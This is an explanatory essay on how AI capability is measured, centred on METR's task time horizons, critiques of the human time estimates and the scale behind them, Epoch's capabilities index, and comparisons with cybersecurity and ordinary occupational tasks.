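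Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by hiding a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them from the rest. The curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is the time people spend getting started, which made up much of their time on the shorter tasks in METR's recordings. Getting started adds minutes to the human time without making the task much harder for an agent.

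The overall match is also good partly because the tasks vary so much in length. METR found that human time accounts for 83% of the variation in success rates across tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. When a reader on the forum LessWrong repeated the calculation without the single-step tasks, the figure fell to about half. Human time very reliably separates a one-minute task from an eight-hour one, but it is a much rougher guide to which of two afternoon-long tasks will be harder for an agent.

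### Why two tenfold gains can differ in size

Going from 3 minutes to 30 and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold gains in time horizon, so they cover the same distance on METR's chart. If the curve is flat in the middle, the first is a much smaller gain in capability than the second.

Suppose the difficulty of a 3-minute task is 0, that of a 30-minute task is 0.4, and that of a 5-hour task is 2.4. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one Nguyen and Fithian describe. If β is 1, an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and the formula gives these success rates:

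| Agent's 50% time horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 92% | 88% | 50% |

The first tenfold gain adds at most ten percentage points at any length, while the second adds between 32 and 38. Someone who used all three agents would barely notice the difference between the first two but would find the third a different kind of tool.

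By coincidence, this problem only partly affects METR's published figures. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these estimates were almost identical to METR's figures, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons were. The flat stretch is short, and a model's estimated ability depends on its results on tasks of every length, so the straight line gives a good estimate of ability even though it is wrong in the middle of the scale.

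METR's chart therefore seems to record the models' ability at METR's tasks well, but the labels on its axis are somewhat misleading. Correcting them would make the time horizons more accurate but the chart a worse picture of ability. Nguyen and Fithian add that if the relation does bend, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons at all.

### How accurate the human times are

All of this assumes that the human times are accurate. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume METR measured them well and chose representative tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are missing most often for the longest tasks. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, the number of those with a measured time fell from six to five.

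In a 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated the size of the errors. He compared different people's times on the same task, and experts' guesses with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the guesses came within a factor of four. So if an expert guesses that a task takes eight hours, its true length is usually between two and 32 hours.

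*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which is a reason to distrust the guessed times. The post also says that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours could get about the same measured time as one that takes them 1 to 100. This is because METR averages only successful attempts, and someone who would need 80 hours is unlikely to finish.

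Even random errors in the human times can inflate the longest time horizons. Suppose 20 tasks each take eight hours, but errors put some down as three hours and others as 20. The longest tasks in the collection will then include many whose times are too high, and an agent that solves a "20-hour" task may have done only eight hours' worth of work. Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how the time horizons changed, and extended the pattern backward to estimate what they would be with no error. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, which were further from the top of the scale. Barry stresses that the method is very uncertain and that the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

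Another kind of error affects every task equally. If METR's contractors were all slow by the same factor, every human time and every time horizon would be too long by that factor. The doubling time would stay the same, because the ratios between time horizons would not change. This is why ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time much steadier than the time horizons. With a possible 2.3-fold error in either direction, a model with a measured time horizon of 12 hours could have a true one anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Random uncertainty in the human times mattered less, widening the confidence intervals by 14%.

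If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished faster than an average contractor. The longest tasks would then look too short, and time horizons would really be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this effect. Witkin suspects the opposite error, that the times recorded for the longest tasks are too high. Nobody can tell which error is larger unless METR releases more data about who attempted which task.

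### Whose time counts

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained its code. That gap is large even when converted into months of AI progress. It equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings of the time horizon, or 8 to 15 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

According to METR's results page, the contractors who did software tasks had more experience than those who did machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. An hour on the scale may therefore represent less work in machine learning than in software. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post that estimates time horizons on another machine learning benchmark, discusses whether the human times should include help from AI. METR let the people who attempted its RE-Bench research problems use language models, which raises the standard an agent has to meet and so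 shortens its time horizon. The WeirdML estimates instead assume a researcher who works without AI. As more professionals work with AI, estimates of how long a task takes a person will need to include the date they were made.

When AI is compared directly with people, the result can depend heavily on which people are chosen. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% time horizon over the same period. It is calculated by plotting success rate against task length for the people and for the model, and finding where the two curves cross. When the curves are nearly parallel, a slight change in either, such as from testing different people, can move the crossing point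 enormously.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a result, equal to about 845,000 years. In the discussion, the measure's inventor acknowledged that if better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The predicted date for AI to reach human level would move much less, from early to late 2026. METR's 50% time horizon is far steadier because it doesn't use the human failure rate.

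### How a few tasks can carry a result

In 2025 the best models' time horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. That December, a critic on LessWrong counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original collection, the range that mattered most for that year's progress.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The critic counted only six of these longer tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have been reluctant to train cybersecurity skills because attackers can use them too, in which case the model's time horizon partly reflected a decision about safety.

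METR had also published a description of each HCAST task. A company that wanted a longer time horizon could make or buy training exercises on the same topics. With so few tasks in the range, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon. The critic did not accuse any company of doing this deliberately. AI companies have commercial reasons to train models on machine learning and cybersecurity problems anyway, and that training would have much the same effect on the chart.

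Barry's note for METR reports a partial check that leaves out the public tasks, about 15% of those in version 1.1. Most models' 50% time horizons change by only 5% to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose time horizon falls by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of four RE-Bench problems on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at making programs run better in general. So the result is probably genuine, even though it depends heavily on four problems.

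Because of the shape of METR's curve, an agent can do better on some tasks and no worse on any, yet get a lower 50% time horizon. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional careless failure there makes it flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Kwa's note for METR describes how better results on very hard tasks can similarly lower the 80% time horizon. Both effects occur because the curve's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately.

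The choice of tasks also affects the trend, as the shorter doubling time after the January 2026 revision showed. Some of that difference may come from the choice of models, because METR based the new trend on 11 leading models and the old one on 17. Nobody has a list of all software work from which to draw a fair sample, so there is no correct mix of tasks to compare either version with.

METR's defenders have a good answer to the charge that the exponential trend comes from the statistics. A METR employee replied to the critic that many other curves fit the success rates about as well and still give exponential growth. Barry tried 11 alternatives on Opus 4.6, and most lowered its 50% time horizon, but the results stayed within METR's very wide confidence interval. The full trend also rests on many more tasks than the 14 that mattered in 2025.

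### Lewis on the missing scale

Even with more accurate human times and more tasks, we would not know whether doubling a time horizon means doubling capability. Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI can show this, because none has equal intervals, so the same gain in score can reflect different gains in capability at different points on the scale.

The Celsius scale has equal intervals, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Ratios also require a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Exam marks have neither property as a measure of mathematical skill. Someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but the marks don't show that they are 50% better.

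His argument runs as follows:

1. Statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a big leap" are about the size of differences in capability, so they need a scale with equal intervals.
2. A score is two steps removed from capability. It measures how well a model does a certain kind of task, and that is only related to what people mean by capability.
3. A loose relation is enough to preserve order, since the better scorer is still probably the better model. It can stretch or shrink the differences between models by any amount.
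4. Every current measure of AI has a loose relation of this kind, so none can show how much better one model is than another.

Lewis argues that time horizons are no exception, because a true zero and equal intervals are properties of time, and assuming that capability shares them leads to absurd results. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute gain between two versions released a few months apart would be a larger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

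He suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because of how human time relates to difficulty. As a problem gets steadily harder for someone, the time it takes them tends to multiply. A child might need seconds for a sum and weeks for a problem from a PhD exam, but few would say that a doctoral student is thousands of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The scores on METR's tasks fit this explanation, since Lewis found that each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

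The absurdity disappears if we count doublings instead of minutes, as METR's chart does when its vertical axis is logarithmic. Opus 4.5's time horizon is about 13 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds, and Opus 4.6's is about 1.3 doublings above that. On this scale, the chart shows steady progress, and only the time horizon in hours grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian's results give this reading some support, because their ability estimates line up with the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

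Lewis would answer that those estimates have equal intervals only in the log-odds of passing METR's tasks. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. This is a real regularity in how well models pass tests, but it doesn't follow that each extra unit makes the same difference to how good an engineer the model is.

Lewis himself draws a hopeful comparison with early thermometers. They also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, but scientists arrived at a true scale of temperature by improving their theories and instruments together. Finding a flat stretch in METR's scale and correcting for it is similar work. Lewis thinks AI is harder to measure, because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, and designers keep changing the tests to suit the newest models.

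That last problem affects the apparent independent confirmation that defenders of the chart often cite: both METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024. Lewis suggests that the kind of task used in both measures may have changed at about the same point. METR's collection combines single-step tasks with longer ones made up of many steps, and long tasks magnify small improvements. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by five points, while its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Many of the newer benchmarks in Epoch's index also test reasoning over several steps.

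The suggestion could plausibly explain a change in pace between the GPT-3 era and the present. It explains less about recent years, because GPT-4 was already past the join in 2023, with a time horizon of about four minutes, and METR has found faster growth since 2024 than since 2023.

### What the scale can support within software

Ranking models doesn't require a unit, so errors in the hours barely affect it. Few people would dispute that Opus 4.6 is better at software than GPT-4, whatever the true length of the tasks. Rankings of close rivals are less reliable, because a handful of tasks can reverse them. A large ratio between two time horizons also doesn't always mean that one model is clearly better, since a model with a 15-minute horizon may be only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon.

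Growth is more robust than the hours themselves. The combination of the corrections above that is least favorable to Opus 4.6 leaves out the public tasks and adjusts for errors in human time. Barry puts the resulting time horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. That difference is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. It would matter much more to an employer than to a forecaster.

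The data support projections less well than they support estimates of past growth. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. They fit equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts were very different. METR defends the exponential by pointing out that it fitted the data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date), and that growth has not slowed. Neither finding shows how hard tasks will be if they are longer than any in the data.

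Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not rise in a straight line with human time beyond about a day. It could stay nearly flat, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise unusually steeply. If it is nearly flat between a day and a week, models could reach a one-week time horizon with little improvement in ability. If it rises steeply, the same gain would require a much larger improvement. METR's November 2026 update extended the scale into this range, mostly with estimated human times. The update's full title says that capabilities are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure", and Kinniment and colleagues agree with their critics that measurement is getting harder.

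The level claim is the weakest. Even within software, "an eight-hour task" can mean different amounts of work depending on who did the timing, how well they knew the code and whether anyone timed it. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores avoid these problems by leaving out human time, but they don't show how long a job a model could be given. METR's chart seemed to apply to other work because it used hours, which are its least reliable part.

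## Do other abilities rise with software ability?

METR's ranking of the models is fairly reliable, even though its estimates in hours may not be. Anyone can score the same models on other kinds of work to see whether the models that are best at programming also do best there. Researchers have also directly measured how fast other fields are progressing, so that they can compare them with software.

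Models can rank in the same order on two abilities even if those abilities improve at different speeds. Suppose software time horizons double every four months for five years and contract-drafting horizons double every 12, as in the earlier invented example. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so the correlation between them is 1. But after five years the software horizon has grown about 33,000-fold and the contract horizon only 32-fold. Correlations between scores can therefore support the ranking claim but not the other two.

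### How a common factor comes out of a table of scores

Factor analysis and its close relative, principal component analysis, look for a few underlying quantities that would reproduce most of a table of scores. Here are four invented models and three invented tests, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Coding | Math | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Q | 55 | 40 | 25 | 40 |
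| R | 45 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| S | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this table the best weights are equal, so the sum amounts to each model's average. The average score on every test is 50, and the squared distances of all 12 scores from 50 add up to 7,000. If every model scored its own average on every test, the squared distances would add up to 6,000. The common factor therefore accounts for 6,000/7,000, or 86%, of the variation.

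Subtracting each model's average from its scores leaves only zeros in the math column. Q is 15 points above its average in coding and 15 below in images, and R is the reverse. A component that gives coding a positive weight and images an equal negative one accounts for the remaining 14%.

These models differ mainly in one general ability, as one would conclude from the 86% alone. But a buyer who chose between Q and R by their coding scores would pick Q, which is worse overall.

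### How Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Real tables of scores are full of gaps, because few people run old models on hard new benchmarks or new models on easy old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the gaps with a formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

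Models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale. If GPT-4 beats an older model on one test and a newer model beats GPT-4 on another, GPT-4 links the older and newer models. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three or fewer scores. Epoch AI publishes the continuing results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it currently describes as combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points determine the rest of the scale.

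The index doesn't use data on how long people take to do tasks, so it provides a partly independent check on METR's chart. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of each model's time horizon from its estimated capability, and tested the line on the remaining models. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

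The check is only partly independent because the index includes coding benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's time horizons less accurately than guessing the same value for every model would have. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accounted for 75% of the variation in time horizons. The comparison with any one benchmark involves few models, so SWE-bench's poor result may be due to chance, but a measure of coding ability can apparently agree more closely with a science exam than with another measure of coding ability.

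How general the index is also depends on which abilities people have chosen to test. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean toward fields such as mathematics and reasoning, and note that benchmarks are far from covering all economically useful work. Such an index could closely track METR's chart without showing whether models had improved at negotiation or nursing.

### The factor on which Claude models stand out

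Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The largest component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, near the lower end of the most heavily weighted benchmarks. Coding scores therefore tend to rise with other scores, but these weights don't show that they are the best guide to general capability.

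Half is much less than the 86% in the invented table, and much of the other half looks like noise. To separate noise from real patterns, the analyst compared the components with those from a table of random numbers of the same shape. Only one other component stood out, and only marginally. It gives positive weights to tests in which an agent operates software or does office work, and negative weights to video questions, a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When the analyst described this pattern to a colleague, he or she answered, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

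Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI calls the two explanations for why scores rise together the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, one underlying ability raises all the scores, while in a contingent world, developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. The Claude pattern is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents without investing similarly in mathematics, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

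That matters mainly for the growth claim. Epoch's analyst points out that in a contingent world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". In that world, faster progress in code would predict faster progress in law only if someone were also paying to improve models' legal ability.

Other researchers agree that the scores rise together but disagree on how many abilities lie behind them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, while Ilić found one in the same year. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that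 cover most of human intelligence, whereas AI researchers have mostly analyzed whatever benchmarks existed. Factor analysis can't identify an ability that none of the benchmarks test, such as patience with a difficult client.

A scale that works for AI models may also fail for people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds several levels of human performance to the ECI, reports that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Because no single order of difficulty can be right for both, the post tries four skill axes. The level claim compares AI with people, so a factor derived only from comparing AI models with each other can't establish it.

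### What remains among models of the same age

Epoch AI has also calculated how well different benchmarks agree on the order of the models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the ranking claim, because a coding score predicts a model's rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

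But the general improvement from one generation of models to the next inflates correlations for benchmarks that cover a long period. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the example of METR's time horizons, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019.

In the invented table, the rank correlation between coding and the overall average is 0.8. Suppose P came out in 2020, S came out this year, and Q and R came out in the same month in between. The high correlation comes from P and S, which differ so much that any test would put them in the right order. But the coding test ranks Q and R, the two models a buyer would have been choosing between, in the wrong order.

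Statisticians can estimate what would remain if all the models had the same release date, using a partial correlation:

r = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²) × (1 − r_yt²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between two benchmarks, and r_xt and r_yt are their correlations with the release date. Epoch's figure for r_xy is 0.73, and the date correlations used here are hypothetical. If both were 0.6, the correlation between the benchmarks after controlling for release date would be 0.58. If both were 0.8, it would be only 0.25. Epoch's figure is compatible with either case, but for someone choosing between this month's models, a score on one benchmark would be a much better guide to the other in the first case.

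Training compute has a similar effect, since a model trained with ten times the compute will tend to do better on all kinds of tasks. Models of the same age and size differ mostly because of the companies that made them. Some of these differences should still support the ranking claim, because a company with better methods or engineers may do well at everything, but others, like Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, work against it.

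So the correlations justify using coding scores to rank GPT-4 below Opus 4.6 in general ability, but not to choose between two new models for a law firm. The firm would do better to look at scores on tasks closer to its own work. Epoch has begun to publish separate indexes for some fields, including mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These use the same scale as its general index, so a model can score, say, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

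### METR's study of other fields in 2025

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, most of them outside its own collection. For each benchmark, it needed only published scores for many models and some idea of how long the tasks take people.

Both were often rough. Many developers had published only an overall percentage, which can't determine both the height and the steepness of METR's curve. For those benchmarks, METR assumed the same steepness it had found on its own tasks, a value of about 0.6 for b in the earlier formula, and calculated the time horizon that would produce the score. For a mathematics contest, Thomas Kwa estimated how long contestants should spend on each question from his experience of taking the exam four times. For another set of mathematics problems, he timed himself with a small app he built.

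The assumed steepness can distort the trend. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success falls much faster with task length than b = 0.6 implies. When METR used 0.6 as a test, newer models' somewhat better scores turned into much longer time horizons, which made growth look faster than it was.

Time horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming were between 50 and more than 200 minutes, and they doubled every two to six months. METR's own collection of software tasks was in the middle, at about 100 minutes and four months. METR reasonably concluded that its software results were not an outlier, but two to six months is a wide range for similar trends. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every six months grows 16-fold, while one that doubles every two months grows about 4,000-fold.

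Time horizons for operating a computer were roughly 50 times shorter than those for software, but were growing at a similar speed. METR described computer use as about two years behind, which is consistent with that gap, since a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. The measurements came from two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but that may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where an agent can read the underlying text of a web page. According to Ho, a typical OSWorld task in 2025 took a person under two minutes, and people succeeded on about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI systems succeeded on a little over 40%.

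Driving is the only physical task in the study. METR measured Tesla's self-driving software by how long it went between failures, and found that this interval doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but exponential growth can be much slower in one field than in another. A measure that doubles every 20 months grows a little more than twofold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

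Video questions did not fit the method. A question about a long video can take as few steps to answer as one about a short video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If its accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage explained this slow decline, METR used a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. For GPT-4o-mini, doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and possibly not at all.

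METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models on it. In those cases, it considered the link between task length and difficulty too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

METR also acknowledged that its sample of fields may be skewed, because benchmark designers may prefer fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing. The sample included so few fields with slow progress that METR couldn't tell whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

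### Time horizons in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most repeated measurements outside METR's own work, although METR's collection also includes some cybersecurity tasks. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. At the time, METR estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half on METR's own tasks, roughly 15 times as long.

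A newer study by the firm Lyptus Research used ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of about three hours in the study. Security horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the model's software horizon was now about four times its security horizon. Part of this gap may come from the study's limit on how much text a model could process per task.

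Most of the jump from six minutes to three hours must come from differences between the two studies in tasks, human times and set-up. A real trend of that size would mean about five doublings in the ten months between o3 and Opus 4.6, or one every two months, which is far faster than either study found within its own data. Any comparison of levels from different studies, including METR's, needs the same caution.

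The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly measures models' cyber ability on one set of tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% time horizon and limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI also calculated from METR's published data that the 80% time horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period.

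Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer show at what task length it would start to fail. AISI says that without its token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The measured time horizon therefore depends partly on that limit, and it understates what an attacker using more tokens could get from the same model.

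AISI also tests models on simulated company networks that have no active defenses. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. Growth in cybersecurity ability looks much like growth in software ability on these results, as one would expect of such closely related fields, but the levels differ by a factor of four or more.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary occupations

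Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on tasks much further from software. They started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of the tasks that make up each occupation, and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected about 12,000 examples of 6,648 such tasks and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it got at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without changes, though it might be worse than an average employee's work.

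The models succeeded 60% of the time, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the same curve to METR's data. A model that succeeds on 60% of 90-minute tasks would succeed on 53% of 15-hour tasks if it followed the flatter curve and 34% if it followed the steeper METR curve.

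In the paper's title, a crashing wave is progress when the curve is steep, and a rising tide is progress when it is flat. With METR's usual b of 0.6 and time horizons doubling every four months, success on tasks of a given length climbs from 20% to 80% in about a year and a half. If the curve is flat, models improve on all tasks together. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, getting from 20% to 80% would take about seven years.

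Mertens and colleagues also report a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but they warn against relying on it. A model's time horizon doubles when the model improves enough to offset the extra difficulty of tasks twice as long. That takes a gain in log-odds of only about 0.08 on their flat curve, compared with about 0.33 on the steeper curve they fitted to METR's data. The best models gained roughly 0.4 a year on the survey's tasks, which would double the time horizon every two or three months on the flat curve but only about every ten months on the steeper one.

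Measured by success rates, AI is improving faster at software than at office work. Three doublings a year on METR's tasks correspond to an annual gain of about 1 in the log-odds of success, more than twice the gain in the survey. Comparing doubling times gives the opposite ranking. Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates, with good reason, but equal steps on either measure may not mean equal gains in ability.

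Time horizons on these tasks are absurd if taken literally. The formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models together gives a 50% time horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% time horizon of under three seconds. The curve's slope is 0.08 per doubling, about a third of METR's minimum of 0.25 for a meaningful time horizon. By that standard, which METR applied to video questions, most of this work has no time horizon to compare with the one for software.

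Mertens and colleagues looked for a flaw that could explain the flat curve. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed the slope, and separate curves for each model in the survey were about as flat as the combined one. Errors in the reported task lengths could flatten the curve, but the lengths would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5. They think the most likely explanation is that their tasks are more varied and have no single right answer.

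The survey's format may matter as much. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the model had no files to open or colleagues to ask. In an actual job, finding information and dealing with other people take up many of the hours, so much of the work that makes a task long may have been done before the model saw it. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not represent this kind of work.

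Success rates also varied between occupations. The highest was 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only the tasks that involve text. Computer and mathematical occupations were a little below the average, at 55.6%, although their tasks were also among the longest. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. These similar gains are some of the best evidence for a broad rise in ability, because the survey covers so many kinds of work. They also suggest that the slower pace, compared with METR's, is due to the kind of task as well as the field.

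Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, and task length made no measurable difference across the survey's 600 ratings of legal answers. In the example used so far, by contrast, model B could draft contracts that take a person ten minutes but would usually fail at longer ones. The failure rate would be the useful number for a law firm, which would also need some way to identify the bad answers.

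### Levels and speeds side by side

The table lists these measurements, which come from different years and test conditions. The levels are 50% time horizons unless the table gives another measure.

| Field | Level | Doubling time | Latest models covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | About a working week | 3.6 months | November 2026 | Faisal |
| Same, longer period | – | 196 days since 2019 | Late 2025 | METR |
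| Science questions, contest math, competitive programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Mid-2025 | METR |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning | Similar to software | Early 2025 | METR |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months | Mid-2025 | METR |
| Video questions | Length barely predicts difficulty | None | Mid-2025 | METR |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 | Early 2026 | The Decoder |
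| Cybersecurity, AISI | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 | February 2026 | AISI |
| Text-based tasks from most occupations | Just over 70% success on 90-minute tasks | 2.7 months, but depends on a nearly flat curve | Third quarter of 2025 | Mertens and colleagues |

Most of the doubling times are between two and six months, which is the strongest support in this section for the growth claim. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those rows cover mathematics, programming, science questions and hacking, where a program can usually check the answer. Self-driving improves much more slowly. The doubling time for ordinary occupations agrees with the others only if one ignores the warning that accompanies it.

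The evidence for the level claim is weaker. METR expected gaps of several orders of magnitude, and the measurements show them in both directions. Models were far behind their software level at computer use, but they could answer questions about videos much longer than any programming job they could finish. The gaps also vary with the field, the test and the amount of computing allowed, so a forecaster can't correct for them with a single fixed adjustment.

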